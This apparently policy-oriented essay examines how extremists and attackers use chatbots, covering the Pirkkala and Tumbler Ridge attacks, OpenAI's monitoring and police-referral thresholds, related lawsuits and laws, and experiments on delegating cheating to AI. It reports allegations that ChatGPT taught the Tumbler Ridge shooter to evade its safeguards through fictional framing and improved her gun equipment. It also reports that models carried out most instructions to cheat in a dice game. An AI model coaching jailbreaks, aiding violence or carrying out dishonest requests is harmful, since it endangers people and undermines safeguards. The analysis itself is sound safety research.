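Glazzard and colleagues raise the more serious objection that AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't transform what they can do. They use the idea of an affordance, which is something a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. A chatbot can have many theoretical uses for terrorists and still offer little that they need in practice.

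Three questions help in assessing terrorists' use of generative AI: what it can do, how easily they can get it, and what effect its use has. For propaganda, the technology does well on the first two because it increases volume and speed, lowers costs and is widely available. But availability has limits. In Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only about 13% of people used the internet in 2025. The effect of using generative AI is the most doubtful of the three.

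Their doubts rest largely on how propaganda works. People filter what they read through their existing beliefs and the people around them, and ignore most of it, so they don't join a group just because they read something online. Everybody else, including governments that oppose terrorism, also uses AI to produce more material. All of it competes for readers' attention, so a terrorist group that doubles its output may not gain any readers.

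Supporters may also think less of a group that relies on machines for its message. Glazzard and colleagues expect this to matter especially to jihadists, who value canonical religious sources and are unlikely to accept an algorithm as an authority. Consistent with this, Wells notes that the AI news anchor did not become an established method after its 2024 bulletins, and that ordinary video, audio and image production remained the main way of making propaganda.

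Wells notes that organized criminals took up generative AI much faster than terrorists did, for fraud, sexual images and fake identities, although both groups could use the same free and simple tools. Lack of skill or money therefore doesn't explain the difference very well. Wells also doubts that moderators could be stopping AI-made terrorist material, since so much other terrorist material gets through. He suggests that terrorists may be content with what they already have.

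If that is right, refusals have not been the main thing holding extremists back, because many would have had little reason to ask chatbots for help. A rise in demand could then expose how weak the safeguards are, even if the models get no worse.

Broekaert and Clarke, writing on Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, agree that AI only moderately worsens likely scenarios such as propaganda, but they answer that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It lists propaganda and recruitment among the areas where AI will matter most, because AI greatly reduces the cost of persuasive content.

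Under this answer, most of what Glazzard and colleagues claim is right, but efficiency matters more than they suggest. A bomb-maker who works twice as fast still needs materials, a target and nerve. A propagandist mostly writes, translates and posts, so halving the time this takes may nearly double the output. Glazzard and colleagues also observe that terrorism is a form of communication, and that terrorists have been quick to adopt communication technology since the newspapers of the 19th century. The history they describe gives more reason to worry about propaganda than about new weapons.

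Translation also avoids two of their criticisms. It makes a text available to people who couldn't read the original, so it doesn't have to compete for the scarce attention of a single audience. It can also keep the original's authority, because the words still come from a preacher or newspaper that supporters already trust, and most readers won't know that a chatbot was involved. It would be harder for an AI-made sermon to gain either attention or authority.

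Volume matters mainly when someone is removing the material. If a platform takes down nine out of every ten leaflets, supporters can offset the removals by posting ten times as many. But in a September 2025 review, Wells found little evidence that terrorist material had surged, or that AI-made propaganda was reaching new groups or influencing its audience more. Later sources give more examples but no comparable measurement of the total.

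The case for tailoring is weaker still. In *Terrorist financing in the age of large language models*, written for the British think tank RUSI, Blazakis (2026) argues that chatbots could help terrorists write personalized and culturally tailored appeals for money at unprecedented speed. Chatbots can surely write such appeals, but it is unclear whether the appeals would bring in more donations. Glazzard and colleagues think earlier fears about precisely targeted political messages were drastically overblown, and they found no evidence that terrorist groups were using AI to target individuals this way.

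The present evidence suggests that chatbots have made extremist propagandists more efficient but have not transformed their work. This still deserves attention, because efficiency is most of what a propagandist could want from a chatbot. Translation is probably the largest gain and also the hardest for a chatbot company to prevent, since a moderator, a journalist or a court interpreter could make the same request.

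Because of that difficulty, some of the work falls to whoever distributes the finished material. *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* (Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could expose many more people to terrorist propaganda and shorten the time between recruitment and violence. It calls for counterterrorism efforts to concentrate on limiting access to the propaganda. A platform can remove an Islamic State pamphlet without knowing whether a person or a chatbot translated it.

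Wells expects extremists to use AI more as the general public uses it more. He compares AI with cryptocurrency, which terrorists adopted more slowly than analysts had predicted, partly because the public was slow to adopt it. Chatbots have spread much faster, especially among the young people extremists try to recruit. More terrorism cases will therefore involve chatbots, and investigators will have to work out whether a suspect found a new way to do harm or used ChatGPT for propaganda because they already used it for everything else.

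## Two attackers who used ChatGPT: Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge

Supporters of extremist groups often discuss chatbots in channels that researchers can read. But someone planning an attack alone may tell only the chatbot, and then only the company that runs it can notice. Two teenagers used ChatGPT before attacking schools, one in Finland in 2025 and the other in Canada in 2026. Both cases are tests of account monitoring, which can act only after the user has typed something. OpenAI noticed the Canadian attacker's activity eight months before the attack.

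### Hundreds of queries in Pirkkala

A 16-year-old boy stabbed and injured three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, southern Finland, in May 2025. A district court later convicted him of attempted murder, according to *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. The court imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found that he didn't understand his actions or their consequences. The public health authority ordered him into involuntary treatment.

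Police said he had made hundreds of searches using AI before the attack. The AI Incident Database's *AI search technology* lists stabbing, anatomy and school attacks among the subjects. Some of these searches may not have been ChatGPT conversations, since "searches using AI" could include other tools.

The evidence about his manifesto is weaker. Reports on the day of the attack said that a manifesto attributed to him claimed he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. DW later reported something different, that he had written the manifesto itself with ChatGPT's help. It is unclear which words, if any, came from the chatbot.

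It is also unclear whether ChatGPT refused any of his questions or whether OpenAI flagged his account. On its own, a question about anatomy looks like homework, and one about school attacks might come from a worried parent, so a classifier that judged each question separately could reasonably have let most of them through. In April 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that some risks become clear only from a pattern over one long conversation or several conversations, and said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize them.

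The psychiatric finding suggests that the threat of a ban or prosecution might not have restrained him. He could have known that ChatGPT was a machine without understanding what he was about to do.

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself.

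OpenAI's automated system had detected her ChatGPT account the previous June. According to a letter from O’Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, to Canada's AI minister, staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed it but did not contact the police, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The people suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). This claim is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because the company's threshold required a threat to be both credible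 and imminent. A reviewer could believe that she was dangerous and still find no sign of when she might act.

She then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it missed her, and the company discovered the new account only after her name became public. The ban may therefore have left OpenAI knowing less about her than before, since its staff had connected the warning signs to an account she no longer used. They had also told nobody outside the company who might have kept watching her.

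OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. According to the Canadian site SeekYourSounds, the provincial government says OpenAI had a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the attack and didn't mention the account. The company asked for the RCMP's contact details the next day.

### How ChatGPT answered her

The company and its critics describe the conversations very differently. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarized two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, the later of which relied on unnamed sources. According to one, ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. According to the other, it praised a piece of gun equipment she had made and later suggested how to improve it.

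If those reports are right, she used an ordinary kind of jailbreak that worked well in West Point's test. Getting the method from the chatbot itself is more unusual, and is a separate failure of safety training.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It counts over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and over 500 suggestions that the attacker get professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that relays a TechCrunch report on the company's court filing. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many violent requests ChatGPT answered. The refusals are some evidence that safety training worked, but they only partly help OpenAI's case, because account monitoring exists to catch users who keep asking after hundreds of refusals.

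### A lower threshold for calling the police

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring cases to the police. A user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June.

Her letter dates this work to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If so, OpenAI apparently didn't go back and apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review, in which OpenAI would reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

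OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems are. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

### 1.2 million false alarms, or 1,200

Seeing that a company should report someone is easier after an attack than before it, when its staff have to pick that person out from an enormous number of others who write about violence.

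OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose one in a million of them would seriously hurt someone if nobody intervened, and software detects 99% of these dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,190 dangerous people and 1.2 million others, so roughly one alert in a thousand would be right.

Human review changes the picture a great deal. OpenAI's staff escalate a limited number of the flagged cases for a deeper investigation. For illustration, assume that the first reviewers pass on 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the others. Assume that the investigators then refer 90% of the remaining dangerous users and 10% of the remaining others to the police:

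| Stage | Dangerous users | Other users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1,200 | 1.2 billion | 1 in a million |
| Flagged by software | 1,188 | 1.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 1,069 | 12,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Referred to the police | 962 | 1,200 | 4 in 9 |

The police would get about 2,200 reports, nearly half of them justified, which is far better than 1.2 million mostly worthless ones. But at five minutes each, just the first reading of all 1.2 million would take 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 full-time staff.

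Human review also misses dangerous users. In this example, the software misses 12 of them, and the reviewers and investigators together drop another 226. Something similar happened with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whom the software flagged but staff decided not to report. More sensitive software would not have helped in that case.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are guesses. If only one user in ten million is dangerous, only 7% of the reports to the police would concern dangerous users. The stages also aren't independent, because the investigators read much the same words as the reviewers, and a thriller writer's draft that alarms one may well alarm the other. Users who aren't dangerous in this sense may still be making real threats or be in serious distress, so reporting them can still be useful. O'Leary's letter promised work on transparency about police referrals,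 and published counts of flags, bans and referrals would be a much better basis for the estimate.

### Reporting sooner, and what it costs

The best argument for reporting sooner is that the police can check things a company can't. A reviewer at OpenAI has the conversation and the account's history, but police may be able to find out whether the person has access to guns, has threatened anyone before or is already known to local mental health services. They are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes as the company, and they can often clear an innocent person without an arrest. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report.

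OpenAI argues for restraint because police turning up at somebody's door can be distressing. That is a fair concern for the 1,200 people in the last row of the table, some of whom would be frightened teenagers or novelists. Reporting might also lead people who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them to stop mentioning those thoughts to a chatbot. That would be a loss if the chatbot would have steered them toward help.

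Bill C-34, a Canadian bill on online safety, has also raised privacy concerns. An opinion article in the Epoch Times warns that the bill's penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue would push AI companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. In its statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), Canada's Department of Justice lists protection against unreasonable searches among the main rights that the bill could affect.

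Stricter monitoring could also drive dangerous users to services that nobody monitors, or to open-weight models at home, where no company can review their chats. OpenAI gives a hint of this in its filing. It says that after a run of cautious answers, the shooter wrote that she disliked ChatGPT's newer updates and would use another model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI has an interest in this version, and it doesn't establish that she went elsewhere. She was also complaining about the answers, not about the risk of being reported.

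But displacement has limits too. After OpenAI closed her first account, the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another with the same company instead of moving to an unmonitored system. Many people will accept a lot of monitoring to use a chatbot that is convenient and works well, especially if they don't think much about the monitoring.

These objections are strong against sending the police every flagged conversation, but much weaker in a case like this one. Staff had already read the conversations, so the first intrusion on her privacy had already happened. According to the plaintiffs, the people who knew the case best wanted to report it. A rule that let trained reviewers report threats they believed were credible, even without a specific date, would add only a small part of the burden of automatic reporting. Such a rule might not have prevented the shooting, since nobody can know what the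 police would have found or done.

### The lawsuits

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits in California, where OpenAI is based. In early September 2026 their lawyers announced 30 more on behalf of school staff and students, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province sued later that month, and by November there were 41 cases.

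OpenAI first tried to have the cases heard in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quoted the company's argument that the shooting involved local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs replied that almost everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little.

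OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the cases in November and again in December. It argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

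The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist knows the patient and has years of training in judging risk, but has to rely on memory and notes. OpenAI had the shooter's exact words and a team whose job was to assess them. The plaintiffs would arguably have a stronger case if they based it on what the reviewers did rather than on how the chatbot talked.

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. She ordered the release of court papers describing them on December 8, with narrow redactions for weapons guidance and third parties' names. The two sides still have to argue over sealing parts of the complete logs. The logs could settle some of the dispute about what ChatGPT refused and what it supplied, but not whether OpenAI legally owed the victims anything.

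### A duty to interrupt, but not to report

Canada has no new reporting duty yet. Bill C-34, the online safety bill, went to a parliamentary committee that planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). The bill had not passed by November 19, when experts urged MPs to approve it.

Under the bill's text, as published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, then direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. The bill's main duties for chatbot companies don't include telling the police, but the government could add further emergency measures by regulation, and these might include reporting. Even social media companies would only have to disclose what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying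 the police.

Sending someone to a crisis line is a sensible step between ignoring them and calling the police, and it suits people who are frightened by their own thoughts. It would do less to stop a determined attacker, who can simply start a new chat. The duty also depends on the user expressing an intention, and someone who presents a shooting as fiction, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly did, has not clearly done so.

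The bill therefore gives companies less reason to report users than the Epoch Times article suggests, at least until regulations change that. A cautious company might still report more people, because it can't be fined for an unnecessary report but might be fined for failing to act.

### Grievance before any threat

Account monitoring of this kind looks for signs of violence, but many people moving toward violence first spend a long time dwelling on grievances. Emily Klein, who studies extremism at Moonshot, told DW that AI can speed up that process by validating people's grievances and encouraging their existing beliefs. Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School sees chatbots taking on part of the role of extremists in conflict zones, who once coached lone attackers over social media. Some lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT for support instead.

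The study by Dukić and colleagues examined this earlier stage. Their simulated users moved from early exposure to extremist ideas, through firmer belief, toward harmful action, and the researchers scored the risk in each of about 1,800 replies from one to five. For the mainstream chatbots, the average rose slightly, from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. But the scores were broadly the same whether the user was just exploring or close to acting, so the chatbots were no more careful with users who were closer to causing harm.

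Chatbots also tended to keep the style of answer they began with. If a chatbot sympathized with a complaint about migrants without challenging it, it was likely to keep doing so as the complaints got worse. The riskier replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than directly encouraged violence, and a system that searches for threats could easily miss them. Companion chatbots were riskier than general-purpose ones. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down while recognizing where they might be heading.

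Claude's result is encouraging because it shows that a chatbot can respond to a grievance without endorsing it or shutting the person out. The users were researchers following a script, so the test can't show whether such a reply changes anyone's mind. Dukić and colleagues recommend that companies build ways to refer people to help well before a threat becomes imminent, instead of relying on refusals and bans. Such referrals would reach many more people who were never going to hurt anybody, but mistakenly offering someone a counselor does much less harm than mistakenly sending the police.

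## Does knowing it is a machine restrain people? The experiments

Companies and police can try to stop people who ask a chatbot for hateful material, but people also restrain themselves. Somebody who would enjoy a racist leaflet may still be too embarrassed to ask a colleague to write one. Experiments can help show whether the same person would be less reluctant to ask a machine. Disclosure rules don't address this, because lawmakers wrote them for people who might not realize they are dealing with a machine.

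### Laws for people who might be fooled

California's bot law took effect on July 1, 2019, and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to deceive people in California in order to sell them something or influence their vote, if the person using the bot intends to mislead them about whether it is artificial. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, a 2025 analysis of a bill to widen the law, says lawmakers were mainly worried about deception in commerce and politics.

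The law covers some people who knowingly use chatbots, such as someone who runs one behind a fake account to swing an election. It wouldn't cover someone who used the same account only to torment a religious minority, because no sale or vote is involved. California's *AB 410* (2025) would have required every bot to identify itself, whatever its purpose, but its legislative record shows that it stalled in committee that August.

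California's newer laws have similar aims. The California Legislature's *SB 243* requires operators of companion chatbots to clearly notify users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Most of its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. In September 2026 the governor signed another law, which requires companies to disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

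The European Union's main disclosure rule is Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 50*, developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must also mark AI-made text, pictures, audio and video so that software can detect them. For the marking rule alone, systems already on the market had until December 2, an extension that the law firm Ropes & Gray traces to amendments adopted in June. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the rules are meant to help people recognize AI and to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation.

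A notice that ChatGPT is a machine changes nothing for someone who asks it for a hateful leaflet, and much of what that person does next is outside the AI Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media is not covered, unless they regularly earn money from doing so. Organizations must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. But the text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so an extremist newspaper that meets both conditions might be exempt.

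The marking rule is more relevant to knowing misuse because the developer must apply the mark whether or not the user wants it. A mark could help a social network recognize a generated picture, but it would discourage the person requesting the picture only if they knew about the mark and expected it to cause them trouble.

### Asking a colleague

Suppose someone wants a leaflet urging neighbors to drive out a religious minority, and needs a colleague's help to write it. The colleague may refuse or look disgusted, and other people may overhear. The person may feel guilty, or worry that the colleague will tell the boss or the police.

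A chatbot weakens some of these restraints but not others. It can refuse, and the company's record of the request is probably more exact than a colleague's memory. But the user doesn't see anyone react with disgust, and usually nobody else is in the conversation. The users who told researchers that they were curious or having fun were describing their motives, which doesn't show what they would have asked of a human.

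The right human comparison also depends on the user, and isn't always a disapproving colleague. A committed neo-Nazi can ask another neo-Nazi, who may be glad to help, so a mainstream chatbot may be less helpful to them than a person would be. Someone who keeps their prejudices private may not dare to ask anyone, and may turn only to a chatbot.

### Cheating through a machine

The most thorough experiments on asking machines to do something wrong concern cheating for small sums of money. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, many of them using a simple dice game. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned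 60.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left this to a simple program. Those using the program gave it instructions in one of three ways:

- They wrote exact rules, stating which number to report for each possible roll.
- They chose a set of examples to train it on. One set was honest, another was somewhat inflated and the third reported only sixes.
- They gave it a goal, using a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

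A second study with 801 people let participants report the rolls themselves if they didn't want to use the program. About half of those with the choice used it. The results for this group were almost the same as in the first study:

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program with exact rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
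| A program with a goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial toward profit leaves the program to work out the lie, and can avoid thinking about it more easily than someone who spells it out by writing a rule that turns every roll of one into a six. Honesty also fell when people wrote exact rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, so handing over the task may weaken restraint a little even when the instructions are explicit.

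The 15% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. A person who turned the dial at random would have had a 14% chance of landing on it. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the drop in honesty is real, though its size depends on the measure.

Vague requests can serve the same purpose with hateful material. The X users who asked Grok for "vulgar" comments in March 2026 didn't have to write racist abuse themselves, or even explicitly ask for it. A person can make such a request and still tell themselves that the chatbot went too far.

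### Machines and human helpers compared

These two studies compare using a machine with doing the task oneself, so they don't show whether people would ask a machine for something they wouldn't ask of another person. To compare those requests, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in plain language for both a human and a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human to.

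In a second version, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax on it to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the final sample intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Neither human raters nor GPT-4 could detect a difference in dishonesty between the instructions for the chatbot and those for the human.

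The bigger difference was in how often people and machines obeyed the requests. In the dice game, another 975 people received instructions without knowing whether the writer had meant them for a human or a machine. They could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, but when the instructions called for full cheating, about half reported honestly and earned less. In a later test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

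Across the dice and tax games, human helpers carried out roughly 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, and machines roughly 60–95%. So even if people asked machines to cheat no more than they asked humans, they would get much more cheating from machines. A hundred such requests in the dice game would produce about 95 dishonest reports from machines and perhaps 40 from people. Köbis and colleagues add that machines make delegation easier and therefore more frequent, which would raise the number of bad requests even if their proportion stayed the same.

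This result doesn't automatically apply to hate speech. Köbis and colleagues accept that the leading closed models have strong, though imperfect, safeguards against it. The human helpers were also strangers with no interest in the cheating, unlike the friends an extremist might ask. A mainstream chatbot may therefore refuse to write a leaflet that a sympathetic person would write. An abliterated model is much more likely to comply, as the machines in the dice game did.

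The researchers also tested whether reminders could make the models more honest. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the dice game. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked best. Someone who wants a hateful leaflet would not add a ban on producing one, but an operator could attach it automatically. Köbis and colleagues doubt that this is practical on a large scale, because each kind of task would need its own ban.

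One of their supplementary studies offers better evidence that people feel freer with machines. Participants chose a helper after seeing how each candidate had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest helpers, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Similarly, in the 2023 chat logs, people who wanted toxic text tended to start with models that seemed likely to write it. Picking a machine with a bad record may feel more like choosing a tool than recruiting an accomplice.

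### Less guilt at the checkout

People may also feel less guilty when they are dealing with a machine. Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked shoppers in three studies whether they would report an error at a checkout. People were less willing to report it with an AI checkout or an ordinary self-checkout machine than with a human cashier. The less humanlike they thought the machine was, the less willing they were.

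Giroux and colleagues traced the difference to weaker guilt. They ruled out several other explanations, including that shoppers thought a machine was less likely to catch them. They suggest that people feel some obligation to consider a cashier's interests, but treat a machine as a partner in an exchange and feel they owe it nothing beyond the transaction.

These studies measured what people said they would do, and reporting a checkout error isn't much like requesting a hateful leaflet. The bigger difficulty is that the guilt concerns different people. A shopper might feel bad about the cashier, but someone requesting a leaflet has cause to feel guilty mainly about the family it targets, who are human whether a person or a chatbot writes it. A chatbot can remove the discomfort of involving another person in something vile without removing any guilt about the victim. Many people who want such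 a leaflet presumably feel little of that guilt anyway, so the embarrassment of asking someone may have restrained them more.

If people feel guiltier with humanlike machines, developers might try to restrain users by giving chatbots more human personalities. This may make decent users more considerate, but it may also give abusive users a persona to target. Some users tried to dominate Microsoft's Zo despite its persona.

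### Embarrassment, witnesses and blame

People seem to worry less about a machine's opinion of them. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people disclosed sensitive things more readily when they believed the listener wouldn't judge them. Not feeling judged can help someone admit to a health problem, and it could also make it easier to ask for a racist joke. But these studies were about what people revealed about themselves, not what they wanted a machine to produce.

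Having witnesses doesn't reliably stop people from mistreating machines. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) cites a supervised school project in which nearly 40% of students were abusive toward an animated character, often in sexual terms. Classmates may have encouraged the abuse by laughing, while the adults did too little to discourage it. A witness's effect depends on who the witness is and whether the person wants their approval. Some of the users who publicly had Grok undress women in images evidently wanted an audience.

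Using a machine may also reduce how much others blame a person. Giroux and colleagues describe an experiment in which people blamed humans less for making a harmful decision jointly with an AI than for making one alone. In another, people judged it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian to protect its passenger than for a human driver to do so. Neither experiment measured punishment. The first, as they describe it, also doesn't show whether sharing the decision with another human would have reduced the blame just as much.

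Someone who asks a chatbot for a hateful leaflet might therefore hope to be blamed less, or might claim that the chatbot wrote it, though a court need not accept this excuse. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than delegating to a human, because a spoken request to a friend usually leaves no record, while a company may have every word typed to its chatbot. This should restrain people who think about it. Exposure clearly alarmed the members of Storm-2139, but many users may never consider who could read their chats.

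### People who abuse robots also abuse people

Averages can hide large differences between people. Strait and colleagues studied Twitter users who had written to Bina48 and Sophia, two humanlike robots with their own accounts. They picked 20 people who had abused one of the robots and 20 who hadn't, then read the 50 tweets each person had posted closest in time to their message to the robot. Abuse included racism, sexual remarks, threats and insults such as calling the robot stupid.

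People who had abused a robot were also abusive in 15% of their other tweets, compared with 3% for everyone else. The study was small, but this large difference suggests that knowing the target is a machine doesn't make everyone abusive, and that much of the abuse comes from people who are often abusive to humans too.

The study can't show why the two kinds of abuse go together. Because the tweets came from around the same time, some of these people may have been in a bad mood rather than habitually unpleasant. Everyone in the sample was also writing publicly on Twitter, where many people insult strangers they know to be human. The study also looked at people insulting a robot, not asking it to help them hurt somebody else.

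Strait and colleagues also cite experiments in which people felt less empathy for a robot than for a person and were more willing to abuse it. Both findings can be true if most people are somewhat less considerate toward machines without becoming cruel, while those who are already cruel take more advantage of the freedom. Chatbots would then attract hateful requests from a small number of people with bad intentions rather than turn ordinary users into bigots.

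### Trolls who got bored

Some people also lose what they enjoy about being cruel when they are talking to a machine. Foote and colleagues tested chatbots on people in seven Reddit communities who had recently posted toxic comments, which moderators had removed and a toxicity detector had scored high. About 12% of those invited agreed to take part, giving 893 participants. Some were in a control group, and the others had 553 private conversations with chatbots that encouraged them to think about how they behaved online.

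About a fifth of the conversations contained hostility. Some participants cursed, mocked the bot or tried to jailbreak it, but the bots stayed calm throughout. Foote and colleagues observed that those who tried trolling "quickly got bored and gave up". This may be because trolls want to upset somebody, and a chatbot can't be upset.

Another person's distress would stop some people, but trolls enjoy it. Replacing the human with a chatbot could therefore remove a restraint on people who would otherwise be careful, while also making trolls less interested.

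The evidence for boredom comes from reading conversations, and the study had no human moderators for comparison. Trolls might have got bored with a patient human too. The participants had also agreed to discuss their behavior, so they weren't typical of people who seek out a chatbot to abuse. Some of Zo's users raged at it whether or not it answered, which fits poorly with the idea that they wanted a reaction.

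In the four weeks after their comments were removed, people who had talked to the bots were no less toxic on Reddit than the control group. Many had written thoughtful or apologetic messages to the bots, but the most toxic participants were the most likely to have had hostile conversations. Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who responded well may have been those who rarely caused trouble anyway.

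The bots' tone may have affected how hostile people became. The first bots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and 29% of conversations turned hostile. After the researchers made the bots more casual and had them ask about online behavior in general, 11% did. But the researchers had also changed the invitation, and the response rate fell from about 20% to 9%, so angrier people may have declined to take part. Still, many participants found the bots condescending, which gives companies a reason to try short, plain refusals.

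Staying calm thwarts a troll who is trying to upset a chatbot, but it doesn't stop a user who wants a finished product, such as a leaflet, unless the chatbot also refuses to write it.

### Labels and readers

Disclosure rules could limit the damage if readers gave less weight to material they knew a machine had written. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, policymakers have called for labels partly because people struggle to tell AI-made content from human writing, which makes it easier for influence campaigns to spread. The European Union has adopted such rules, but two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 didn't pass.

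The best direct test found, discouragingly, that telling readers AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, based on a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans that used AI-written messages about public policies. In the 2025 version, Gallegos and colleagues explain that they measured people's views on the policies rather than asking how good the messages were because earlier research had found that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how much it persuades them.

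In another experiment, reported by The Debrief, AI labels made people find accurate information less credible and often made them find misinformation more credible, which is nearly the opposite of what lawmakers want. The researchers suggested that readers may use the label as a mental shortcut instead of examining the content. The experiment measured credibility rather than persuasion, so it doesn't contradict the findings of Gallegos and colleagues, but neither result supports relying on labels to protect readers from propaganda.

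Messages about public policy are milder than hate propaganda, so readers might react differently to a leaflet about their Muslim neighbors that was labeled as written by a chatbot. Some might be disgusted that a campaigner had used a chatbot, while others might think a machine has no reason to lie. The results here don't show which reaction would be more common.

Labels are most likely to help when the harm depends on deception. A fake video of a migrant attacking a child loses much of its force if viewers know it is fake. A sexual image of a real woman can humiliate her even if everyone knows a machine made it, as the pictures posted by Grok's own account did. A racist argument doesn't depend on who wrote it either. In its analysis, the California committee also concedes that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots, but hopes that honest disclosures by others would teach people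 to be more careful.

### The experiment nobody here has run

Cheating at dice and insulting robots are only proxies for requesting hateful material. None of these studies compared what hateful material people request from a human with what they request from a machine. The findings on guilt and cheating make it plausible, but don't establish, that people would ask a chatbot for worse things than they would ask a person for.

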